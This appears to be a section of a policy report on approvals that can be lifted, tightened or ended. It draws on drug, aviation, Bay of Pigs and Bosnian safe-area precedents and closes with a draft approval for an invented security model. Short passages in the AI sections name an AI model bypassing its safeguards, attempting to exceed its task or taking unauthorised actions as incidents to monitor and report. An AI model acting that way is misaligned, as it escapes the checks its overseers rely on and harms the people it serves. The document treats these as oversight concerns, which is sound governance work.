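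## Setting the terms for lifting, tightening or ending an approval

An approver usually has to decide before all the evidence is available, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. An approval should therefore state what evidence the developer must still provide, and what will happen to the permission when that evidence arrives, or if it never does. Medicines and aviation regulators have written such terms for decades, and their experience shows which ones work.

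### The clauses an approval needs

Seven clauses cover most of what can go wrong after an approval:

- Evidence: the question that is still open, the test that would answer it, the result that counts as a pass, and the deadline.
- Payment: who pays for the test and who chooses the tester.
- Reporting: which events the developer must report, to whom and how fast.
- Triggers: the events that tighten or suspend the permission, and what the approver will do about each.
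- Expiry: the date on which the permission ends unless the approver renews it.
- Appeal: who hears a challenge, how long they have, and whether the restriction applies in the meantime.
- Default: what happens if a deadline passes and the approver has done nothing.

The developer should normally pay for the testing, because it earns money from the release. But a tester that hopes for more work from the developer has a reason to be lenient. The approver can reduce this problem by choosing the tester and making the developer set the fee aside before the release.

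An approval should list the results that would loosen a restriction as well as those that would tighten it. If it lists only the results that would lead to suspension, a restriction that turns out to be pointless may never end.

The default outcome when the approver makes no decision matters most if the approver is short of staff, as the US government's testing centre is. If the approval expires, the developer has a strong reason to deliver its evidence on time, but users may lose the model because an agency was slow. If the restrictions lift, a dangerous model could become widely available without anyone having reviewed the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let the restricted release continue for a short, fixed period, but require a decision before access widens.

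### Accelerated drug approval in the United States

The FDA's main form of provisional approval, introduced in 1992, is accelerated approval. It covers drugs for serious conditions when early results are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit, usually while the drug is on sale.

Companies often finish these trials late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the US health department's Office of Inspector General counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

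Those figures leave out trials that companies finished late. A study of 177 required trials, reported by HCPLive, counted them. Of the 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Companies had since finished half of those, typically about a year late.

Drug companies don't always miss deadlines in bad faith. Common causes of delay include changes in standard treatment and in the drug's ownership, according to BioPharma Dive. But research by the law professor Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues, described by Eglovitch (2023) in *Study*, found that manufacturers faced few consequences for delays.

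About 13% of accelerated approvals had been withdrawn when the watchdog counted them. This figure doesn't measure how many drugs failed their trials, because a drug can fail and stay on sale for years, as Makena did.

### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial found fewer early deliveries, although the trial had not shown that the babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial, with 1,708 women, found no significant effect on early deliveries or the babies' health. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval.

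Celia Witten, the FDA official who presided over the hearing, describes deadlines for the manufacturer but none for the agency in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023). The manufacturer had 15 days to request a hearing and 30 more to submit its evidence. It made the request in nine days. The FDA then took until August 2021 to grant the hearing and another 14 months to hold it. The approval ended in April 2023, twelve years after it began and two and a half years after the proposal to withdraw it.

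The failed trial didn't require the FDA to withdraw the drug, because the law said only that the agency "may" do so. Covis, the manufacturer, agreed that the trial had not confirmed the benefit, but argued that the women in the failed trial had been at lower risk than those in the first. It wanted to keep selling the drug for a narrower group during another study. Its evidence for that group came from 87 of the 1,708 women in the failed trial. Covis also argued that withdrawal would leave minority communities, where premature birth is more common, without a treatment, and would make a new trial harder to run.

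The FDA's outside advisers voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit and 14–1 against keeping the drug on the market during a new trial. Most of them thought recruiting patients would be harder if the drug remained on sale. The patient representative said that if offered a place in a randomised trial, she would find a way to get the drug instead. Any provisional release can have this problem, because people who can already get a product have less reason to join an experiment that might deny it to them.

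Congress changed the rules in December 2022, too late to affect Makena. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval or shortly afterwards. It also has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* reports that senior FDA cancer officials had recommended starting these trials earlier.

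It is too soon to know how much the reform will help. In January 2025 the watchdog still described the confirmatory trial as "limited in execution", according to Pharmacy Times (2025). Companies will probably still have many chances to propose solutions before they lose an approval, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. But confirmatory trials can work as intended. IntuitionLabs reports that two approved uses of the cancer drug Tazverik ended in June 2026 after a confirmatory trial found a safety problem.

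### One-year authorisations in the European Union

The European Union's version, the conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year, after which the company must renew it. Before granting one, the regulator must find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks and that the drug addresses an unmet medical need. It must also judge that the company is likely to be able to supply the missing data, and that having the drug immediately is worth the risk of not having the data yet.

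The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* reviews the scheme's first ten years. By June 2016 the EU had granted 30 conditional authorisations and converted 11 into ordinary ones. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and the other 17 were still conditional, none for more than five years. The companies had 87 obligations, nearly all to submit the results of clinical studies. Only 11 obligations received an extension of more than a year, and companies often delivered their data early.

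Most of the required studies were already running when the regulator imposed them, which is probably the main reason for the better record. A company that ignores its obligations also risks a fine of up to 5% of its EU turnover. But the comparison with the United States is rough, because the European regulator was reviewing its own programme, which covered far fewer drugs. A European company that got an extension also counted as on time if it met the new deadline, whereas the American watchdog measured lateness against the original one.

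The EU had not revoked any of the 30 authorisations for lack of evidence. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, later showed that an annual expiry date doesn't guarantee that an authorisation will end quickly. It received a conditional authorisation in 2014. The agency's committee first advised against renewing it in 2023 and repeated that advice three times in 2024, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna (ataluren)*.

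The European Commission, which makes the final decision, sent the January 2024 opinion back to the committee and asked it to consider more evidence, including patient registries. Action Duchenne's *PTC Therapeutics announces European Commission returns Translarna opinion to CHMP for re-evaluation* reported that the drug stayed available in the meantime. The Commission refused to renew the authorisation in March 2025 because the drug's effectiveness remained unconfirmed. Reconsidering the evidence was reasonable for a rare disease with few treatments, but an expiry date has little effect if the approval continues until the review ends.

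Early approval doesn't always give patients early access either. *Do conditional marketing authorisations actually accelerate patient access* (2026) found that conditionally approved drugs took a median of 523 days to reach public reimbursement in Italy, compared with 455 days for drugs with ordinary approval. In Spain the medians were 691 and 534 days.

### Thalidomide and clozapine

Regulators can also approve a drug but restrict who supplies and receives it. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, which Frances Kelsey had kept off the American market in the 1960s, to treat a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA let only registered doctors prescribe it and only registered pharmacies dispense it. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception, and patients could get no more than four weeks' supply at a time.

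These conditions target a specific harm, birth defects, without making the drug less effective for the patients who receive it. The danger to a fetus hasn't changed since 1998, so there is good reason to keep the restrictions, and a condition that lasts for decades hasn't necessarily failed.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other medicines haven't helped. It can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells, which leaves patients vulnerable to fatal infections. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a special programme, and a pharmacist couldn't dispense the drug until the doctor had reported a blood test.

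In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine REMS. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) credited "a long and determined advocacy effort". The programme formally ended on 13 June 2025. The FDA (2025) says it had reviewed 20 years of data to find out whether the risk had changed since clozapine's approval in 1989, whether doctors now knew more about it, and how often they tested their patients' blood.

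The risk remained, and it was still greatest in the first months of treatment. But doctors understood it much better than in 1989, and patients and carers said the programme sometimes stopped people from getting the drug. The FDA therefore still recommends the blood tests but no longer requires them to be reported before the drug is supplied. An AI approver could similarly keep a requirement to log security work but stop making vetted users wait for permission before each project. It should schedule reviews of its requirements in advance, so that they don't depend on a campaign.

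### The buprenorphine waiver

Lifting a restriction may not bring the benefit it seemed to block. Buprenorphine treats opioid addiction and helps prevent fatal overdoses, but people can also misuse it. From 2000, American doctors needed special permission, known as an X-waiver, to prescribe it for addiction. They had to complete eight hours of training and could treat no more than 30 patients at a time. *Barriers and facilitators to prescribing buprenorphine for treating opioid use disorder* describes these rules as a compromise between preventing misuse and making treatment easier to get.

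The government raised the maximum to 100 patients and then 275, and in 2021 it dropped the training requirement for prescribers treating 30 or fewer, according to *At a Crossroads*. Even so, Behavioral Health Business' *It's Not Magic* (2023) reports that only about 6% of registered prescribers had a waiver in 2022. The waiver requirement ended in January 2023.

The University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* summarises a study by Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues, which found that more than 53,600 clinicians prescribed buprenorphine in December 2023, 11,500 more than a year earlier. But the number of patients stayed close to its 2022 level of 810,000 to 830,000 a month.

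Studies of individual states had similar results. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found no change in monthly prescriptions after the waiver ended. In Pennsylvania, *Examining the Impact of Eliminating the X Waiver on Buprenorphine Dispensation* found no significant effect, even in the counties most affected by the opioid epidemic. Relaxing the training requirements earlier had also done little. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* studied communities in four states and found that the number of patients rose only in the Massachusetts communities, by 1.7%.

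Practical help seems to have had more effect. A Michigan programme introduced free consultations and training for prescribers county by county. The numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply in the counties that had joined, but not in those that had not yet joined.

The waiver may still have done harm. After two decades of special rules, many doctors may have come to see addiction treatment as a job for specialists, and a year is a short time to change that. But these studies show why an approver should test whether a restriction is the real obstacle. If a small water utility has nobody who can repair its software, access to a better model may not help it much. An approver could measure a restriction's effect by lifting it for some users before others, as Michigan did with its support.

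### Twin-engine flights

Aviation offers a clear example of regulators relaxing a restriction as evidence accumulated. A US rule kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, in case one engine failed. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency allowed 75 minutes for some Caribbean flights in 1977. It introduced a 120-minute limit in 1985, after airlines asked to fly twin-engine aircraft to Europe, and a 180-minute limit in 1988.

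Under the 1988 guidance, each extension depended on the record of both the aircraft and the airline:

| Limit | Engine shutdowns in flight, per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | About 0.05 or fewer, with a plan to reach 0.02 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engines |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer | 12 months of flying under the 120-minute limit |

The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it judged an aircraft-engine combination. At the stricter rate, there would be about five shutdowns in that time, enough to start looking for common causes. Manufacturers then had to correct the causes they found.

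After approval, the FAA keeps monitoring the shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. If the rate rises too far, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

The FAA won't revoke an airline's approval because of its engine shutdown rate alone, since the rate can be misleading for a small fleet. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown produces a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.01 limit in the FAA's example. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. The FAA therefore looks at the causes first. If it finds a systemic problem, it can reduce the permitted distance instead of ending the approval.

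Twin-engine flights beyond the old limit grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had once thought possible. The agency credits much of this to its design and maintenance requirements.

### Why some conditions ended and others lingered

The biggest difference is who benefited from the evidence. An airline that wanted shorter routes had to show that its engines were reliable, so it had a reason to collect the data. Makena's manufacturer was already selling its drug nationwide and stood to lose from a bad result. An approver can give an AI developer the airline's incentive by approving a narrow release first and widening it once the developer supplies the evidence.

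Timing also helped, because European companies were mostly running their studies before they received permission, while American ones could start later and risked little by delaying. Aviation further benefited from numerical thresholds, so everyone knew in advance what result would justify a longer flight. Without an agreed threshold, Covis could spend years disputing what a failed trial meant.

Thresholds suit problems that can be counted, such as engine shutdowns. No similar count could show how well American doctors understood clozapine, so the FDA needed a broader review to lift its restriction on the drug. An approver that can't set a number can still set a date and list the questions it will answer by then.

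### Where AI differs

Post-approval drug trials take too long to serve as a template for AI. In a study reported by HCPLive, they took a median of 3.5 years after approval. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, and OpenAI had announced GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of releasing GPT-6 Astra. If a developer has a year to deliver its evidence, the model may no longer be available by then. The developer could also avoid an obligation indefinitely if every new version reset the deadline.

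The FAA faced a similar problem with the Boeing 777, which had no service record when it was introduced. The agency created a way to approve long flights without one. The manufacturer had to show that flaws in earlier aircraft were absent from the new design, pass demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system, continuing into early service, for finding and correcting problems. An AI approver could likewise require each new version to be tested against every bypass and serious incident recorded for its predecessors. These tests would not catch entirely new failures, which are probably more likely in a new AI model than in a new jet engine, so new versions would also need fresh tests.

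Harm from AI can also be harder to observe. A patient who falls ill after taking clozapine usually sees a doctor, who can test the patient's blood and report the result. Someone who uses a model to break into a company has reason to hide it, and the company may never learn that a model was involved. A lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

An incident-free period is even weaker evidence of safety when the feared harm is rare. Suppose a model would cause one disaster every ten years on average. The chance of getting through a three-month release without one would be about 97.5% (e⁻⁰·⁰²⁵), so the approver would learn almost nothing from a quiet three months. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by counting engine shutdowns, which are much more common than crashes. An AI approver needs similar warning signs, such as successful bypasses of safeguards, stolen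 accounts and attempts by the model to exceed its task.

In other ways, a hosted model is easier to supervise than a drug. The developer can compare two versions of a safeguard within days and withdraw the model immediately, whereas the FDA acknowledged that some of the drug Makena was still in circulation after its approval ended. Short deadlines are therefore more realistic for AI than for medicine.

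### A draft approval

The draft below is for an invented hosted model called Model A. The public version can find software flaws but refuses to write exploits, while vetted security teams can use the model for both. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Scope.** This approval covers version 1.0 of Model A with the classifiers, tools and fallback model named in the annex. The aim is to help maintainers of widely used software find and repair serious flaws in their own code.
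2. **Evidence.** Within 60 days of release, the developer will deliver two sets of results. One will compare how many repair tasks the public version, the unrestricted version and the best other available model complete. The other will show whether known bypasses help attackers more than other available models do. Both tests must start before release, and the annex states the results that count as a pass.
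3. **Payment.** The approver chooses the testers. The developer pays their fees into a separate account before release.
4. **Reporting.** The developer will report serious bypasses, suspected attacks and unauthorised actions by the model within 24 hours. Each month it will also report how many accounts it has suspended and estimate how many harmless requests it has blocked.
5. **Tightening.** If a bypass gives attackers significant help that they can't get elsewhere, the developer will block the affected kind of request within 12 hours. If it hasn't fixed the weakness within 14 days, the approver will suspend every version that the bypass affects. If nobody yet knows how much the bypass helps, the approver may restrict the model for up to seven days while testers find out. A failed test under clause 2 leads to a decision on new restrictions or suspension within 14 days.
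6. **Loosening.** If tests show that removing a restriction would give attackers no significant extra help, the approver will lift it within 14 days.
7. **New versions.** A new version needs the approver's written agreement, new tests under clause 2 and proof that it resists all bypasses recorded for earlier versions. Evidence that the developer already owes remains due on the original date.
8. **Expiry.** This approval ends 180 days after release unless the approver renews it.
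9. **Appeal.** The developer or affected users may appeal to an independent panel, which will see the approver's evidence and decide within ten days. A suspension stays in force during the appeal.
10. **No decision.** If the developer has delivered everything on time but the approver hasn't decided on renewal, the approval continues once, for 30 days, with the same restrictions. If the developer has missed a deadline, the approval ends on the expiry date. Access never widens without a written decision.

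Clause 9 reverses what happened with Makena, which stayed on the market during the dispute. This protects the public if the danger is real, but honest users lose access needlessly if it isn't, so the panel has less time to decide than the 18 days Fable 5 spent offline. Clause 10 distinguishes between delays by the developer and delays by the approver, and allows only one extension so that the permission can't keep being extended as Translarna's was.

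The draft works best if the approver is independent of the developer. If the developer's management gives the approval, someone outside the company should choose the testers and the appeal panel. Otherwise, the people who want to keep selling the model would also control the evidence against it.

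## Military and peacekeeping authorisations weakened by their conditions

A diluted authorisation is an approval whose conditions remove some of the means needed to achieve its stated purpose. Two well-documented examples are the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961, which the US government organised to overthrow Fidel Castro in Cuba, and the United Nations "safe areas" in Bosnia from 1993 to 1995. In both cases, officials approved something weaker than planners had asked for. The records show how an approver can accept a series of limits that each look reasonable and lose track of whether the plan can still work.

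### The plan for Cuba

In March 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a CIA programme to covertly replace Castro's government. The agency set out to recruit 300 Cuban exiles and train them as guerrillas. But air drops to rebels in Cuba were failing, and Castro was receiving communist weapons and tightening his control of the population. By November the CIA had switched to training most of the exiles for a conventional landing.

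The main account of what followed comes from the Cuba Study Group (1961), an inquiry led by General Maxwell Taylor. Its four memoranda appear in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962*. The group was not independent, because its other members were Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA; Admiral Arleigh Burke, one of the military chiefs who had reviewed the plan; and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother.

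In December 1960 the CIA described the planned landing to senior officials. Between 600 and 750 exiles with heavy weapons would go ashore after air strikes flown from Nicaragua. They would hold a small area and draw Castro's opponents to it, which the planners hoped would set off a general uprising.

The planners chose the coastal town of Trinidad because it was near the Escambray Mountains, according to a National Archives record by Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine officer in charge of the military planning. Castro could not use tanks or artillery against the exiles in the mountains, where 600 to 1,000 guerrillas were already fighting. If the exiles lost the town, they were to retreat into the mountains and receive supplies by air.

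In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, gave this plan "a fair chance of ultimate success", but said success would depend on a sizeable uprising or substantial reinforcements. Officers who inspected the exiles' bases put the odds against surprise at 85 to 15, and warned that a single armed Cuban aircraft could sink most of the invasion force.

### Three changes to keep the operation deniable

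The United States had to be able to plausibly deny its part. American forces could not fight, and the landing had to look like the work of Cubans alone. At a meeting on 11 March, President John F. Kennedy said he was willing to go ahead but could not endorse anything as "spectacular" as Trinidad. He wanted a quiet landing, preferably at night. The State Department wanted the exiles to capture an airfield so that their bombers could appear to come from Cuba.

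CIA staff worked out three alternatives within days. The Joint Chiefs preferred Zapata, a swampy area around the Bay of Pigs, but reported that none of the three was as likely to succeed as Trinidad. According to the State Department volume, some senior civilians seem to have overlooked this, including Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to whom the report was addressed.

Moving the landing from Trinidad to Zapata took away the mountain refuge. According to a military estimate of June 1961, the mountains near Trinidad might support 2,000 guerrillas, whereas Zapata was hard to get out of and had seen little guerrilla fighting. Yet officials repeatedly told Kennedy that the exiles could become guerrillas if they lost the beach, and this assurance greatly influenced his decision to approve the landing. The assault force had trained for conventional battle since November, and its orders were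 to fall back on the beaches. CIA officers did discuss a guerrilla fallback with the brigade's leaders, but they agreed to tell nobody below battalion commander before the landing, to avoid defeatist talk.

The next change weakened the air attack. In January, Hawkins had warned that the planners would be "courting disaster" unless they first knocked out Castro's air force and the ships that could oppose the landing. He wanted as many bombers as possible to attack no later than the day before the landing. The State Department objected that nobody could attribute such strikes to aircraft in Cuba.

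Early in April, officials compromised on a small air raid two days before the landing, with more strikes to follow on the morning of the landing. The pilots in the early raid would pose as defectors from Castro's air force. The Joint Chiefs thought this raid would be indecisive and might alert Castro. Richard Bissell, the CIA official responsible for the operation, said the agency would prefer one all-out attack on the morning of the landing. Eight bombers flew the early raid on 15 April. Their pilots reported heavy damage, but photographs later confirmed the destruction of only five aircraft.

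The planners were therefore relying on the second attack. Kennedy approved the landing at about midday on 16 April. At about 9:30 that evening, his adviser McGeorge Bundy telephoned General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, to say that the bombers could not attack at dawn. They would have to wait until they could fly from the captured airfield.

Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Central Intelligence Agency (Cabell)*, describes how Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told him and Bissell that more air strikes would make the American position at the United Nations impossible to sustain. Cabell answered that it would be disastrous to have no strikes around the beachhead that morning. Rusk allowed those but still refused strikes on Castro's airfields. Cabell's warning about going without the airfield strikes was less clear-cut. He called the likely loss of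 ships serious but not catastrophic, and the likely air attacks on the troops damaging but not decisive. He thought the greatest danger was that the exiles' bombers, without fighters to protect them, could not hold back Castro's army.

Rusk concluded that the airfield strikes were important but not vital. He offered to let Cabell speak to Kennedy by telephone, but Cabell declined. When Cabell told Hawkins and two colleagues about the cancellation, they replied that it would probably cause the mission to fail.

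The exiles began landing early on 17 April. Castro's aircraft sank a supply ship carrying ten days' ammunition and hit another, which ran aground. The remaining ships fled to sea. The exiles ran short of ammunition and surrendered on the afternoon of 19 April. One hundred and fourteen of them died and about 1,200 were captured, according to The GW Hatchet's *Gelman houses last surviving copy of Bay of Pigs document* (1998).

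The Cuba Study Group considered the cancelled strikes probably the most serious of the air restrictions. It also mentioned causes that had nothing to do with deniability, such as inexperienced troops who wasted ammunition and boats whose motors failed. But several smaller restrictions made matters worse:

| Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|
| The exiles could use only B-26 bombers, which many countries owned | They had no fighters to protect the bombers or ships |
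| Their bombers had to fly from Nicaragua | Each needed about nine hours before it could attack again |
| American contract pilots could not fly in combat | Tired Cuban crews had few replacements |
| No Americans sailed on the freighters | Two freighters fled, one of them 218 miles south of Cuba, before the US Navy intercepted them |

Officials relaxed some of these limits during the battle. On the second day, American contract pilots flew and the bombers used previously forbidden napalm. On the third day, Kennedy allowed unmarked Navy jets to protect the beachhead for one hour, but the bombers they were meant to cover arrived almost an hour early and two were lost. These concessions exposed American involvement and did not save the exiles.

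### Why nobody reassessed the whole plan

Kennedy asked for several reassessments of the plan, but each dealt only with the latest change. The Joint Chiefs considered the plan four times after 15 March but never reviewed its final form, which reached them two days before the landing. Officials took the Joint Chiefs' silence for approval. To keep the plan secret, officials usually handed out papers at the start of a meeting and collected them at the end, and they seldom wrote decisions down. No one below the president had authority over all the departments involved.

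Time pressure was another reason to go ahead. The exiles had to leave Guatemala soon. Kennedy's advisers believed that disbanding them would look like abandoning the effort to free Cuba, and they expected Castro to grow stronger.

In October 1961, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, blamed the agency's leaders for the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Deseret News' *Secret document blames CIA for Bay of Pigs* quotes his finding that they failed to tell Kennedy that success had become doubtful or to recommend cancelling the operation. Bissell replied in *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell, January 18*, where he distinguished the agency's responsibility from the government's.

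Taylor's evidence partly supports both men. Bissell had argued for a stronger air attack and tried to save the dawn strikes. But on 16 March he had judged a revised Zapata plan better, on balance, than Trinidad, and a month later he saw no point in Cabell's appealing to Kennedy. Three days before he approved the landing, Kennedy also received an enthusiastic report from Hawkins on the exiles' readiness. If even the planners sounded confident, Kennedy had less reason to suspect that his conditions had ruined the plan.

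Kennedy had until noon on 16 April to cancel the main landing. Bundy's call came nine and a half hours after that deadline. By the time Cabell and Rusk finished discussing the strikes, the first boats were about to go ashore, and Cabell said it was physically impossible to stop them. The last change therefore came when the only choices left were to restore the strikes or let the landing go ahead without them.

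The same thing could happen with an AI release if someone weakens a safeguard, or withdraws a tool that defenders rely on, after the developer has published the weights. An approver can guard against this by setting a deadline for changes that falls while it can still refuse the release.

### Whether the landing could have succeeded

The best argument that the plan would have failed anyway is that the exiles were too few. Even with enough ammunition and control of the air, they would have had to hold a 36-mile beachhead against a much larger army that arrived quickly. They had few replacements for their losses, and the bomber crews could not have provided continuous cover from Nicaragua for long. Castro's police made a coordinated uprising impossible after the landing. The Taylor memoranda conclude that the beachhead probably could not have survived long without substantial help from Cubans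 or open American intervention. Bundy also thought the invasion would have failed even if the dawn strikes had succeeded.

Burke and Dulles disagreed with the group's conclusion and thought that with ammunition and air cover, the exiles could have held out much longer and destroyed many of Castro's tanks and guns on the roads. A local victory might then have encouraged defections and a wider revolt. Nobody can test this, and both sides had reputations to protect. Dulles had run the agency that planned the landing, and Bundy had passed on the order that weakened it.

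Their argument is also mostly about Zapata. Trinidad offered a retreat into the mountains, so a defeat on the beach there might not have ended the operation. But the Joint Chiefs' assessment of Trinidad also depended on an uprising or reinforcements. The restrictions almost certainly made the defeat faster and more complete, but that doesn't show the original plan would have overthrown Castro.

The landing was close to the all-or-nothing case described earlier, because the troops depended on the ships for ammunition and the ships depended on control of the air. Once they lost that control, the exiles had little chance of achieving even part of their aim.

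Most of the restrictions protected a cover story. Kennedy had a reason to limit American involvement, since open intervention could have led to a full US invasion. But a ban on American combat troops served that purpose whether or not the exiles' bombers could pass as Cuban. The cover story was already weak. An official had remarked in December that the exile force was well known throughout Latin America, and a New York Times reporter knew about the landing plans by 5 April. The Taylor group concluded that the operation was too large to deny plausibly, and that officials should have recognised this by about November 1960.

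Refusing the landing would have left Castro in power and the exiles angry, and might have somewhat weakened Kennedy's standing in Latin America. The landing also left Castro in power, and it led to deaths, prisoners and a public humiliation. Refusal was therefore better than the operation he approved, even if he was right that a larger one was too dangerous.

### The safe areas in Bosnia

Refusal is much harder to defend in the case of Bosnia. By spring 1993, Bosnian Serb forces were close to capturing Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia crowded with Muslim refugees. On 16 April the Security Council declared it a safe area under Resolution 819, according to the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). In May the Council added Sarajevo, Tuzla, Žepa, Goražde and Bihać.

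Resolution 836, adopted in June, gave the UN's peacekeepers a mandate to "deter attacks" on these areas, monitor ceasefires, occupy some key points and help deliver aid. It did not explicitly require them to defend the towns. It allowed them to use force in reply to bombardments and incursions, but added the words "acting in self-defence". Governments could also use air power to support the peacekeepers, in close coordination with the UN. The 1999 United Nations report describes the agreement in the Council as a "minimal consensus".

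Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali estimated that deterring attacks through military strength would take about 34,000 more troops. He also offered a "light option" of about 7,600, but warned that it could not guarantee the defence of the areas and would rely on the threat of air strikes and the cooperation of the warring sides. The Council chose the light option, and governments were slow to send even those troops.

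Governments disagreed over troops partly because they did not want their soldiers killed in someone else's war. The United States favoured air strikes but would not send ground troops, while European governments with soldiers in Bosnia feared that air strikes would provoke attacks on them. The UN also wanted to remain impartial because its aid convoys needed permission from the armies whose lines they crossed. These aims were serious, but they were separate from protecting civilians in the enclaves.

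Air power was supposed to make up for the missing troops, but the smaller force also made it harder to use. A few hundred lightly armed peacekeepers in an isolated town were too weak to stop an assault, and Bosnian Serb forces could easily take them hostage in response to an air strike. This made the threat of strikes least credible where the peacekeepers were weakest. In May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces seized several hundred peacekeepers after NATO bombed ammunition depots near the Bosnian Serb headquarters, and commanders became even more reluctant to request strikes.

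### The fall of Srebrenica

Srebrenica's defenders agreed in April and May 1993 to demilitarise the enclave. They gave up some weapons but kept others, and at times raided Serb villages outside. Serb forces kept their heavy weapons around the enclave. By 1995 a Dutch battalion guarded the area, but it was short of fuel, ammunition and men because Serb forces blocked supplies and kept soldiers on leave from returning.

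The Serb attack began on 6 July. The Dutch commander asked for air support several times, but requests had to pass through the UN's chain of command before NATO could act, and his superiors refused or delayed them. Aircraft bombed Serb vehicles on the afternoon of 11 July, but the strikes stopped after the Serbs threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers and shell the refugees. The town fell that day. Over the following days Serb forces murdered at least 8,372 people (Global Issues, *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide*, 2024).

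A larger force might not have prevented this. The 34,000 troops would have had to cover six areas, and nobody knows whether their governments would have let them fight. But events later that summer suggest that the limits on force mattered. After the UN moved peacekeepers out of exposed positions and brought in heavy artillery, NATO bombed Bosnian Serb targets for more than two weeks, and the Serbs withdrew heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. Air power was not the only cause of the withdrawal, because Croatian and Bosnian government troops were also winning on the ground.

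The peacekeepers carried out some of the mandate without the missing troops. Aid reached the safe areas, though irregularly, and Srebrenica survived for two years after it had seemed about to fall. But deterring a determined attack, which mattered most to the people in the town, required more than the peacekeepers had.

The Council could have changed the mandate at any time. In May 1995 General Bernard Janvier, who commanded the UN troops in the former Yugoslavia, urged it to withdraw most of the peacekeepers from the eastern enclaves and rely on air power. Members did not want to abandon the towns, but they did not send a force able to hold them. Withdrawing the peacekeepers would have made air strikes easier, but it might also have invited the feared attack on the enclaves.

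If the Council had refused to create a safe area in 1993, Srebrenica might have fallen then, with similar killings. A mass evacuation could have saved lives but would have helped the Serbs drive Muslims out of eastern Bosnia. The clearer mistake was to keep calling the enclave safe. An honest description of what the peacekeepers could do might have led some residents to leave and some governments to offer more help. A developer that releases a restricted security model should likewise tell hospitals and utilities which attacks it cannot help them stop, so that they don't give up other protection.

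### How much two failures can show

Both cases are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often restrictions cause failure. Suppose governments approve 100 operations, 80 under tight political limits, and a quarter of each group fails. Twenty operations with limits would fail, and five without. Someone who studied only the failures would find limits in 80% of them, even though the limits made no difference to the failure rate.

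Inquiries are also biased, because investigators know what went wrong and look for the decision that caused it, while officials have a reason to blame conditions that someone else imposed. The Cuba Study Group traced the ammunition shortage to the air restrictions, but if the ships had got through, the same restrictions might now look like prudent diplomacy.

Some tightly constrained operations have achieved their aims. In 1954 the CIA armed a few hundred exiles to overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, while the US government denied its role. The exiles fought poorly, but propaganda and a few aircraft helped persuade army officers that the United States might invade, and Árbenz resigned when they would not fight for him. The operation only had to frighten the army, which a small force could do, and Eisenhower replaced aircraft that the exiles lost. It achieved only its narrow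 aim, and decades of repression and civil war followed. Bissell had worked on the operation, and its success probably made the Cuban plan look more promising than it was.

The UN had a better result in Macedonia, near the wars in the former Yugoslavia. From the start of 1993 it stationed roughly a thousand troops there, mainly to watch the borders and report trouble. They could not have stopped an invasion, but none came in the six years they stayed. Macedonia might have remained at peace without them. Still, a light force was a reasonable choice, because watching a quiet border required far less than protecting a besieged town.

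These comparisons suggest that a limited operation can still work if its purpose does not depend on the part that the approver removes, or if someone can restore that part in time. In Cuba and at Srebrenica, an armed opponent exploited the missing part within days. Most uses of an AI model have no such opponent, so the military cases are more relevant to releases for cyber defence, where attackers can look for whatever the restricted model leaves undefended.

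## Technologies released in deliberately weakened form

A product released in weakened form can stay in use for decades. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. It also deliberately made the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate for civilians. The weakened encryption could not keep messages secret, but civilian GPS was still useful at lower accuracy.

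### Why short keys are weak

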